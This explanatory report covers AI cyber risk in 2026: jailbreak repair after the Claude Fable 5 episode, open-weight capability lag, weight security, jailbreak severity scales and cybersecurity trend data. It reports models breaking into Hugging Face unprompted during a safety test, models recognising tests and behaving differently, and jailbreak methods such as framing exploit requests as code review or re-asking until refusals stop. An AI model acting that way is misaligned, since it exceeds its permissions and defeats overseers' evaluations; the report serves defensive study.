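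The tests are also becoming more expensive. The leading models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the scores no longer distinguish them. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, was asked to build a harder test around serious, unpublished software flaws. Its founder, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, where his company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a 20-flaw test would cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of running any models on it.

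Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, attributes much of this to companies giving access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess, which makes it hard to insist on more time. He adds that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

Some testers want to begin testing models during training. Testing that starts just before public release is too late to prevent harm like that of July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test and without anyone telling them to.

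Automation could shorten the delay in testing models against new attacks. Newly published jailbreaks used to take weeks or months to reach the standard test collections, because engineers had to rebuild each one from a paper. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 attacks. Each took 28 minutes on average, and the rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the originals. A security team with such a tool could test a new model against attacks published a week earlier. But attackers can build the same tool, and it doesn't find unpublished attacks.

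### Theft of the weights

Protection against theft carries over to new models better than most safeguards, because the same servers, locks and staff rules can protect each one. But the files of a more capable model are worth more to a thief. Someone who would not have spent $10 million to steal a model from 2024 might spend it to steal one that can find flaws in any company's software.

In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers a developer could expect to stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops opportunistic attacks by professionals using ordinary methods. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and many insiders. Level 4 stops routine operations by the leading states' hackers, and level 5 stops the most capable states' top-priority operations. The researchers thought that no company could yet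 reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The security goals that the companies have set for themselves stop well short of that. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not states that targeted it specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND's security levels, with higher levels for more dangerous abilities.

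A government that stole a model might keep it secret. If a thief published the weights instead, everyone would have the model at once.

### How long open-weight models leave defenders

Even if nobody steals anything from an AI company, other developers eventually publish models that can do the same things as its models. The company's safeguards can therefore only lengthen the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare.

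The length of the buffer depends on whichever route opens first:

buffer = the shorter of (time until someone cheaply breaks any capable closed model) and (time until an open-weight model catches up)

Suppose three companies have models that can write a new kind of exploit. Their safeguards hold for twelve months, nine months and two months, and an open-weight model catches up after six. The buffer is then two months. If the company with the weakest safeguards makes them last nine months, the buffer grows to six. Further improvements by any of the three would not extend it, because attackers could use the open-weight model by then.

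In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular hacking skill, and on breaking into simulated company networks. The best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the short tasks and got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, on the simulated networks. The Institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

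Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* has newer figures. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag on hacking at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. In May that year, it found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind in general ability, on average, since January. The lag in late 2026 is therefore somewhere between four and seven months, depending on the ability. It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. The Institute's figures for hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's average for general ability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

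The average lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models is also a poor guide to any particular advance. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its average can't predict whether open-weight models will match those gains.

Once an open-weight model catches up, little prevents an attacker from using it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the Institute's hacking tasks, but the testers overcame this by asking again a few times. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

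Defenders can make good use of a few months in some fields but not in others. A well-run company can install software updates in that time, but developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine usually takes longer. Even with software, defenders can run out of time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 per release.

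Open-weight models help defenders too. During the break-in at Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 as part of its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. The Next Web also reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models' hacking ability has so far left out open models.

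Developers of open-weight models have one kind of safeguard that users can't simply switch off: removing dangerous material, such as papers on enhancing viruses, from the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute sees early evidence that this filtering can remove some harmful abilities and leave useful ones intact, but doesn't yet know how precisely it works in practice. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

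## How fast a broken defence is repaired: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

A company that hosts its own model can repair it after release, and how quickly it does so determines how long attackers can use each jailbreak. In June 2026 Anthropic had to repair Fable 5 under a government order, and it published most of the dates.

### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on a Tuesday. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got round its safeguards essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

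Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government heard about it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

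| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells the government about the bypass |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models go offline for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
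| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### What the new classifier blocks

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the Amazon researchers' technique. The company says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, but too little to help an attacker. A user whose request is blocked gets a notice, and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body,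 tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure applies to one technique. Suppose there are fifty ways to disguise a search for vulnerabilities as ordinary programming, and the Amazon report used one of them. A classifier could block that one every time and still miss most of the others. Only attackers who adapt to the new classifier could show how many of these disguises it blocks. Fable 5 held up in FAR.AI's tests later in July, but FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks among known techniques, so its results don't show how many narrow jailbreaks remained.

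Attackers can also automate the search for a way past a new classifier. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes an attack that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. The attack adjusts based only on whether the system allows or refuses each attempt, so an attacker needs no inside knowledge and can run it again after every repair.

Anthropic didn't want to block the whole class anyway. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

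- **Prohibited:** requests such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use:** work that professionals and criminals both do, such as developing exploits. The classifiers should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders. The classifiers allow much of it but block a large fraction as a safety margin.
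- **Benign:** work such as debugging, which the classifiers should allow.

Searching for vulnerabilities falls into two of these groups. Anthropic wants to block it when Fable 5 could find something that other widely available models can't, and otherwise considers it low-risk. But a request to check code for mistakes looks the same whether the mistake is obvious or one that only a few experts in the world would notice. A classifier can't reliably distinguish these cases from the request, so a stricter one will block more ordinary programmers.

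Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Even a small increase can affect many people. If programmers send 5 million requests a day and attackers send 50, wrongly flagging another 0.2% of the programmers' requests would interrupt them 10,000 more times a day to stop those 50.

Honest users and attackers both still get an answer from Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report in Anthropic's tests. The repair therefore does little to keep those vulnerabilities from anyone. It makes sense if the aim is to withhold abilities that only Fable 5 has, which is how Anthropic describes its goal.

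### The dispute over the danger

White House adviser David Sacks argued for the government that guardrails separated the consumer model from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He considered a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon clearly serious. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks also said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

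Claude Fable 5 had been public for only a few days when officials heard that someone had got past its main protection. They couldn't yet know how much further the same method would go. A group linked to China was also reportedly suspected of having gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor, already known and relatively simple. In Anthropic's later tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask, and that the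 government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings.

These tests are good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced more on harder code. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, suggested an experiment to settle this. Testers would take valuable, unpatched code in which Mythos could find and exploit a flaw but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit the code using Fable 5 and the Amazon technique, while others tried with the weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better, Anthropic would be right about the technique as well as the report.

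The exploit code also casts some doubt on Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. This exploit probably did no harm, because it was simple enough for Haiku 4.5 to write, but the classifier let through a kind of output that Anthropic meant it to stop.

Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. This reported demand was harder to defend than the government's concern, because officials had no reason to expect a model that resisted every attack. CNAS notes that Anthropic's safety document for Fable 5 had already disclosed a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute developed it within hours for single exchanges and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent, though Anthropic did not count any jailbreak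 found before launch as universal.

### Rating a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four criteria:

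- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, scores 0.

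The total gives a provisional level. The assessor may raise it, for instance if the company has no quick way to fix the problem, but may not lower it. If capability gain is 0, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Suppose someone posts a prompt online that makes a model write exploits as good as a leading expert's. It works on many kinds of software, on the first attempt, for anyone who can copy and paste. This jailbreak gets the maximum score on all four criteria and is rated CJS-4. If its finder had reported it confidentially, it would have scored 0 for discoverability, lowering its total. If free tools can write the same exploits a year later, the capability gain becomes 0 and the rating falls to CJS-0, even if the company never fixed anything and the prompt still works as well as before.

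The bypass Amazon found would also rate CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything it unlocked. If the government was right, the capability gain was high. The scale can't settle this dispute, but it shows the need to measure how much the bypass unlocked beyond what weaker models could do. One way to measure this is thezvi's experiment.

Adding the scores together also hides the difference between how severe a jailbreak is and how likely attackers are to use it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in the systems that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws, including CVSS, which rates how severe a flaw is, and EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. Anthropic's first two criteria are closer to CVSS and its last two to EPSS. A severe jailbreak that only one trusted researcher knows and a moderate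 one that is widely shared online could therefore get similar totals, though the company should respond to them differently.

CNAS proposed different criteria for the severity of a jailbreak a few days before Anthropic proposed its own. The CNAS criteria are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting material is, how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, and how deep it goes. Depth means whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange, for a longer conversation or for a long task the model carries out as an agent. Depth matters for hacking because a serious attack takes many steps, but Anthropic has no separate criterion for it. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run the process of reproducing each jailbreak and assessing its severity.

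Who grades a jailbreak may matter more than which criteria they use. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the CJS scale but point out that developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models and have reasons to play them down. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing will be reluctant to announce a CJS-4 jailbreak.

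In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The criteria that Ferreira lists closely match Anthropic's first three. A common scale would let a government compare a jailbreak of one company's model with a jailbreak of another's, which it could not do in June.

### Learning from one example

Before Fable 5, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had studied fast repairs in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that no defence would stop every jailbreak, and asked how well a company could block a new kind after seeing a few examples. One of the researchers, Mrinank Sharma, later led the work on Constitutional Classifiers.

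Researchers took six published kinds of jailbreak and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 variations on each example, aimed at different harmful requests. They trained an existing filter on these variations, mixed with harmless requests, and tested it on new attacks. The success rate of attacks of the same six kinds fell by 99.6%, averaged over three models.

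They also tested altered attacks that the filter had never seen. For a jailbreak that hides the request in a cipher, for example, they switched to a different cipher. Success rates for altered attacks fell by 93.6%. Much of the improvement came from training on the variations. Training on the original examples alone left an average success rate of 12% across both sets of attacks, compared with about 1.3% with all the variations. Another method, which had a language model write text patterns to match the attacks, did well against the original kinds but much worse against altered ones.

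The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues suggest that this was partly because its training included harmless requests from the same collection as the test. A company's real users would send less predictable requests.

The altered attacks were also set in advance, so nobody was searching the new filter for gaps. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a company makes its repairs may be able to design attacks around them. The 2026 experiments on prompt injection are another reason for caution, because training on many versions of a few attacks taught one model little about other attacks and made one detector flag far more harmless material.

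This research is relevant to a current disagreement between Google and outside testers. Google doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The experiments support them for attacks that resemble the examples, but Google is partly right about attackers who adapt. Fable 5's repair is consistent with both views, since Anthropic blocked the reported technique within weeks but has not shown that it blocked the whole class.

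Even a fast repair helps only if the company notices the jailbreak and can tolerate the damage done before the repair. Peng and colleagues say their approach suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs to use the jailbreak over a long period.

### How much the eighteen days reveal

Anthropic announced the new classifier 18 days after the export-control order. Building it took at most that long and may have taken much less, because the 18 days also included testing and negotiation. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had spent two weeks working with the company.

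The usual pace could still be slower. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and might not have given it priority if its newest models had been on sale. With Fable 5 offline, it was losing business every day and had a strong reason to hurry. Withdrawing the model cut off customers, but it also stopped attackers from using the bypass during the repair. If a company keeps its model running while it works on a fix, attackers can use the bypass until the fix is ready.

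Repair speed also has to be set against how often attackers find something new. Suppose they take an average of *T* days after each repair to find another serious jailbreak, and the company takes *R* days to block it. Attackers then have a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

share of time exposed = R / (T + R)

If attackers need 60 days to break a repaired defence (*T*), a model that takes 18 days to repair each time (*R*) is exposed 23% of the time, and one that takes a single day is exposed 1.6% of the time. If attackers need only six days, a model repaired in one day is still exposed 14% of the time. The Fable 5 episode gives a rough upper limit on *R* for one flaw, whose seriousness is still disputed, and it gives no value for *T*.

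Other companies' records suggest that *R* varies greatly. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Neither case shows that a repair was technically difficult, since engineers' speed matters only after the developer has read the report and decided to act.

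Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to collect jailbreak reports and publish how many each model has, how severe they are and how long the developer takes to fix them. Outsiders could use these figures for a few dozen jailbreaks to estimate a typical repair time and see whether it was getting shorter.

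## What the record of cybersecurity shows

The Fable 5 episode covers one repair of one model, but ordinary computer security has a record of more than fifty years, and attackers have had the advantage for most of it. A 1972 report called the design of hardware and software "totally inadequate to withstand malicious attack." Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, consider that just as true today. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, has spent years looking for ways to measure which side is gaining. In *Is Defense Winning?*, Healey, Jain and Dab (2024) quote an old assessment that no known red team had ever failed. The UK AI Security Institute has also never failed in its red-team tests of AI models.

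Billions of people still bank and shop online, so defenders can evidently cope with an endless race against attackers, provided they don't fall too far behind. Security companies publish many figures on whether defenders are falling behind, but all of them are incomplete.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, track the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an average of minus one day for 2024 and an estimated minus seven for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, before the patch came out. Mandiant's annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), concludes that this now happens routinely.

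The average time from patch to exploitation can mislead, because a few flaws that attackers used in secret for months lower it sharply. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws two days after the patch and a tenth 90 days before it. The average is about minus seven days, but an owner who installed each patch at once would have been safe from attacks on nine of the ten flaws.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, publishes figures that a few extreme cases distort less. Its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 23% of the flaws newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 had been used by attackers on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers are speeding up on this measure too, but the typical exploited flaw is still public for weeks before anyone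 reports an attack. The actual time from publication to first attack is shorter because victims take time to notice.

Healey and Jain see the fall from 63 days to five as a good sign for defenders, because attackers have to hurry if owners install patches quickly. That was a reasonable reading in July 2025, and some data supported it. Companies that hire the testing firm Cobalt had cut their median time to fix serious flaws from 112 days in 2017 to 37.

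By contrast, Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). It also found that exploited flaws were the most common way attackers got in, starting 31% of breaches. If attackers begin using a flaw five days after its patch is released, an owner who takes 43 days to install it is exposed for 38 days. Cobalt's customers pay to have their systems tested, so they probably fix flaws faster than most organizations.

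A case from February 2026 shows how little time system owners can have to patch. An AI agent had found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Google's researchers saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven.

### More flaws, but a smaller share exploited

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026, the bodies that assign numbers to security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025. In September, experts had expected about 96,000 for the whole year. Microsoft published around 100 flaws a month before June and 1,415 in October.

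These numbers are less alarming than they sound because they mostly measure how hard people are looking for flaws. A flaw enters the records when somebody finds and reports it, often with a patch ready. VulnCheck credits AI tools with helping to find most of the 2026 flaws. The same flaws existed in 2025, but defenders didn't know about them. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an article from Cisco's security research group Talos, traces most of the new flaws to old code in widely used products.

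Attackers use very few published flaws. Dontje reports known attacks on only 3 of the 975 flaws that Microsoft published in September. Garrity divides the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws by the number published in the same period. This ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck still put it near 1.4% in mid-November.

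But even if attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, the number they exploit can still grow when the total is growing fast. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) and *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) report two other counts of exploited flaws, and all three counts are rising.

| Who keeps the count | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws | Comparison |
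|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January to June | 495 | 10% more than in the previous six months |
| Google | January to August | 141 | 127 in all of 2025 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | to 27 November | 324 | 45% more than in 2025 |

Google's monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The counts differ because each organisation has its own standard of evidence and watches different products. A third of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck counted were in software for managing websites, including many small add-ons for WordPress.

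The falling share of published flaws that are exploited is also weaker evidence for defenders than it looks. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, deliberately does not calculate it. More organisations can now assign official numbers to flaws, so the number of published flaws grows even if software is no worse and nobody searches any harder. If this doubled the number of published flaws, the share exploited would halve without making anyone safer. Evidence of exploitation can also emerge months or years after a flaw is published, so the share for 2026 will probably rise.

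Garrity reports that about 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's exploited list within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. This is a better figure for defenders because it doesn't depend on how many flaws people file. The number of newly published flaws had risen sharply, but early attacks had not yet increased to match.

### Where defenders have gained

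By Mandiant's figures, a typical company took more than 400 days to discover an intrusion in 2011 and 11 days in 2024. Healey and Jain found that detection time fell even after accounting for ransomware gangs, who eventually reveal themselves to demand payment. Companies also detected 52% of intrusions in 2025 before any outsider told them, up from 43% a year earlier.

Intruders' median stay rose slightly in 2025, to 14 days, and was 122 days for espionage. Mandiant can time an intrusion only if somebody eventually finds it, so the best-hidden intruders are missing from these figures. Kutscher describes malicious software that survived on network equipment for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so they can't tell how attackers got in if the break-in happened before then.

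Finding intruders sooner helps less if they also work faster. Criminals who break into networks often pass their access to a partner, such as a ransomware gang. The median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs its partner's tools as it breaks in.

The rising price of phone exploits is another sign of progress. Crowdfense, a company that buys secret exploits and sells them to governments, offered up to $3 million in 2019 for a set that could take over a phone. By 2024 it was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhones and up to $5 million for Android phones. Healey and Jain expect such prices to rise when defenders are doing well, because working exploits become scarcer. But these are advertised offers, and few outsiders know what buyers pay. Prices also rise when more governments want to hack phones, however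 well the phones are defended. Intelligence agencies can also easily afford $7 million, even though ordinary criminals can't.

The clearest success is in Android, Google's phone operating system. For decades, many of the worst software flaws have been memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. An attacker can often use one to run their own code. The languages C and C++ leave it to programmers to avoid these mistakes. Rust, a newer language, has rules that prevent most of them, and its compiler rejects code that breaks the rules before anyone can run it.

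In 2019 Google began moving new Android code to Rust and other safer languages. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, and that their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24%. In 2025 that share fell below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). Google (2025) found about a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws in Android's Rust code than in the same amount of its C and C++ code.

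The percentages alone would prove little, since the share could fall just because other flaws became more common. The number of flaws also fell by more than three-quarters, which is better evidence. But that number includes only the flaws people found, and it doesn't show whether attackers broke into fewer phones. Rust also doesn't prevent mistakes such as forgetting to check a password.

Other software has also improved, though less. Veracode, a company that scans programs for flaws, checks them against a standard list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. The share of programs with none of these flaws rose from 23% in 2010 to 32% in 2020 and 52% in 2025. These figures cover only programs sent in by Veracode's customers, who care enough about security to pay for a scan.

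### Whether fixing flaws uses them up

Google did not rewrite all of Android's old code. It relied partly on flaws in that code becoming rarer as people found and fixed them, which is the exhaustion argument on a small scale. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether flaws do become rarer in this way.

Eric Rescorla raised the main doubts in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004). He used a US government database to check whether people reported fewer flaws in a piece of software as it aged. The rate of reports should have fallen if the flaws were running out, but Rescorla could not rule out that it stayed constant for years.

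He then asked whether finding flaws does any good if the supply barely shrinks. Publishing a fix protects people who install it, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can use it against everyone who hasn't. In simplified form, finding and fixing a flaw reduces harm only if:

p × D > C

Here *p* is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw on their own, *D* is the damage they would have done with it, and *C* is the damage they do to people who patch late. If software has a huge number of flaws, attackers are unlikely to find the same ones as defenders, so *p* is small and the defenders' work may do more harm than good.

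Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found evidence against Rescorla in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They searched the source code archive to find when each flaw entered the code, so they could track the flaws present at the start of the study separately from those in newer code.

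There was strong statistical evidence that the rate at which people reported these original flaws fell, but it fell slowly. Finding half of them took at least 2.6 years, in a system that unusually careful developers had already checked. New code also kept adding flaws. About 62% of the reported flaws and 61% of the code in the latest version were original, so newer code had roughly its proportional share of known flaws even though people had had less time to search it.

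A falling rate of reports can also mean that fewer people are looking for vulnerabilities. OpenBSD's developers care far more about security than most, so the result may not apply to an ordinary company's software.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND obtained rare data from a private group of exploit developers. The data covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, most of them for flaws that were secret when the group found them. Ablon and Bogart checked when, if ever, each flaw became public. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the group's secret flaws.

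Judging by the exploits Ablon and Bogart studied, the flaws that defenders fix are usually not ones an attacker already has. But all those exploits came from one highly skilled group, which may have specialised in flaws that others miss. Ablon and Bogart also couldn't see the flaws that other attackers had found and kept secret.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a higher figure the same year in *Taking Stock*. They counted how often different people reported the same flaw, using records of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered within a year. Their data came from people who report flaws to developers, often for a reward, and who may search in the same places.

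The difference matters for Rescorla's argument. Suppose a secret flaw would let attackers do $10 million of damage, and publishing the fix leads to $1 million of attacks on people who patch late. With RAND's 5.7%, fixing the flaw prevents an expected $570,000 of damage in the first year, less than the $1 million it causes. With a rate of 15% to 20%, it prevents $1.5 million to $2 million. RAND also found that outsiders discovered about 40% of the flaws over the full fourteen years, which would raise the expected benefit to $4 million if the flaw stayed dangerous that long. Slow patching is so costly because it directly increases *C*.

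All three studies are consistent with a supply of flaws that is large and shrinks slowly, if developers don't add new ones too quickly. The studies predate AI tools that can search code at scale, which Dontje thinks will speed up the process. Discovering a new type of flaw has typically produced a burst of reports and then a decline, and Dontje expects a similar decline once defenders have worked through the old code and developers check new code with AI before releasing it. That decline is still a forecast, and in October 2026, when the article came out, Microsoft's monthly total was nearly 50% higher than in September.

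### Why breach counts settle little

Healey and Jain think it is a mistake to judge whether attackers or defenders are winning by counting successful attacks, because the count can rise even when defence is improving. Suppose a country has 1,000 companies online and attackers break into 10% of them each year, which makes 100 breaches. Ten years later, 10,000 companies are online and attackers break into 4% of them. Breaches have quadrupled to 400 a year, even though each company's risk has fallen by more than half.

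Counts also depend on what people notice and report. Google observed 97 zero-days in use in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. Attackers may have become more capable, or defenders may have become better at detecting zero-days. Attackers may also have needed more secret flaws because companies were patching the known ones.

Healey and Jain therefore sort the evidence into three groups and ask what each should look like if defenders were gaining:

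- **Threat:** attackers have to use harder methods, change them more often and leave networks sooner.
- **Vulnerability:** software has fewer serious flaws, and owners fix them faster.
- **Consequence:** attacks cause less damage, and disasters that hit thousands of organisations at once become rarer.

They look for trends that several independent sources agree on. Schneier's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* quotes an email in which Healey wrote that trends matter, not specific figures.

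In mid-2025 they found improvement in the first two groups but not in the third. Data from the research company Cyentia showed companies reporting about 6.5 times as many incidents each quarter as in 2008. Unlike in the invented country, the risk to each company also rose, which growth in the number of companies online can't explain. A typical firm was 3.7 times as likely to have an incident, and the median loss was about 15 times as high.

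However, the average combines opposite trends for large and small companies. Companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were a third less likely to have an incident than in 2008, while small businesses were twice as likely. The largest companies can afford the specialists and tools that work, but many others can't, so most of the people who need these better defences don't have them.

The evidence on ransomware is also mixed, and whether the gangs appear to be winning depends on the measure. The number of victims was at or near a record in 2024, but the gangs' total revenue fell by 35% because police disrupted more of them and more victims refused to pay.

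Healey and Jain suggest that damage can rise even as attacks get harder, because the difficulty drives out the weakest criminals and leaves those who are more capable and more dangerous. Defenders then have to keep improving just to stay where they are. Healey and Jain's optimism about the first two groups looks less well founded than it did, because newer figures from Mandiant and Verizon show intruders staying hidden slightly longer and owners patching more slowly.

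### From email to the telephone

When defenders get better at stopping one kind of attack, attackers often switch to another. One example is email phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that appears to come from someone the victim trusts and asks the victim to open a file or type a password into a fake website. Mandiant's reports traced 22% of intrusions to email phishing in 2022, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Kutscher attributes the decline to better automated defences, such as filters that examine messages before anyone reads them.

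Many companies also began to require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the employee's phone, so a stolen password alone was no longer enough to get in.

Attackers got round both defences by telephone. In one common version, the attacker calls a company's IT help desk, pretends to be an employee who has lost her phone, and persuades the staff to register a new one, which lets him receive the login codes. An email filter can't stop this because there is no email, and the second proof of identity fails because the help desk has given it to the attacker. Voice phishing accounted for 11% of intrusions in 2025 and was the second most common way in.

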